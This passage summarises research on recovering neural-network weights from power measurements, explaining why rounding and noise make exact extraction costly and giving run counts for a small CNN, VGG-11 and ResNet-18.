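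Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) show in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that reading the weights themselves from power measurements is much harder. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and receives noise-free measurements. For each weight, the attacker tries every plausible value and keeps the one that best fits the measurements.

Low precision makes many values indistinguishable. Near 8, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.0030 or 0.0031 to 8 gives exactly 8. A neuron adds up many products, and as the running total grows, rounding removes more of these small differences. For weights late in the sum, the correct value and its neighbor gave the same total on almost every input. In an idealized setting, 150,000 measured runs weren't enough to recover every weight of a small convolutional network exactly, while fewer than ten are enough to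 recover an AES cipher key.

A copy that is merely as accurate as the original takes far fewer runs, but the number rises steeply with depth.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free runs for the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The first figure is less than one run per hundred weights, whereas raw-output attacks typically take tens of queries per weight. This attack needs fewer runs because each simulated run includes a measurement for every weight. Storing all the measurements for the ResNet-18 attack would take about 2.2 terabytes at one byte each, but the attacker needs those for only one weight at a time. The computing for that unsuccessful attack cost more than $5,000.

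Noise removes much of this advantage. A small amount of noise raised the number of runs needed for the small network about a hundredfold. Qaiss and colleagues found that extracting even the first layer of a network at a realistic noise level takes more than ten million runs.
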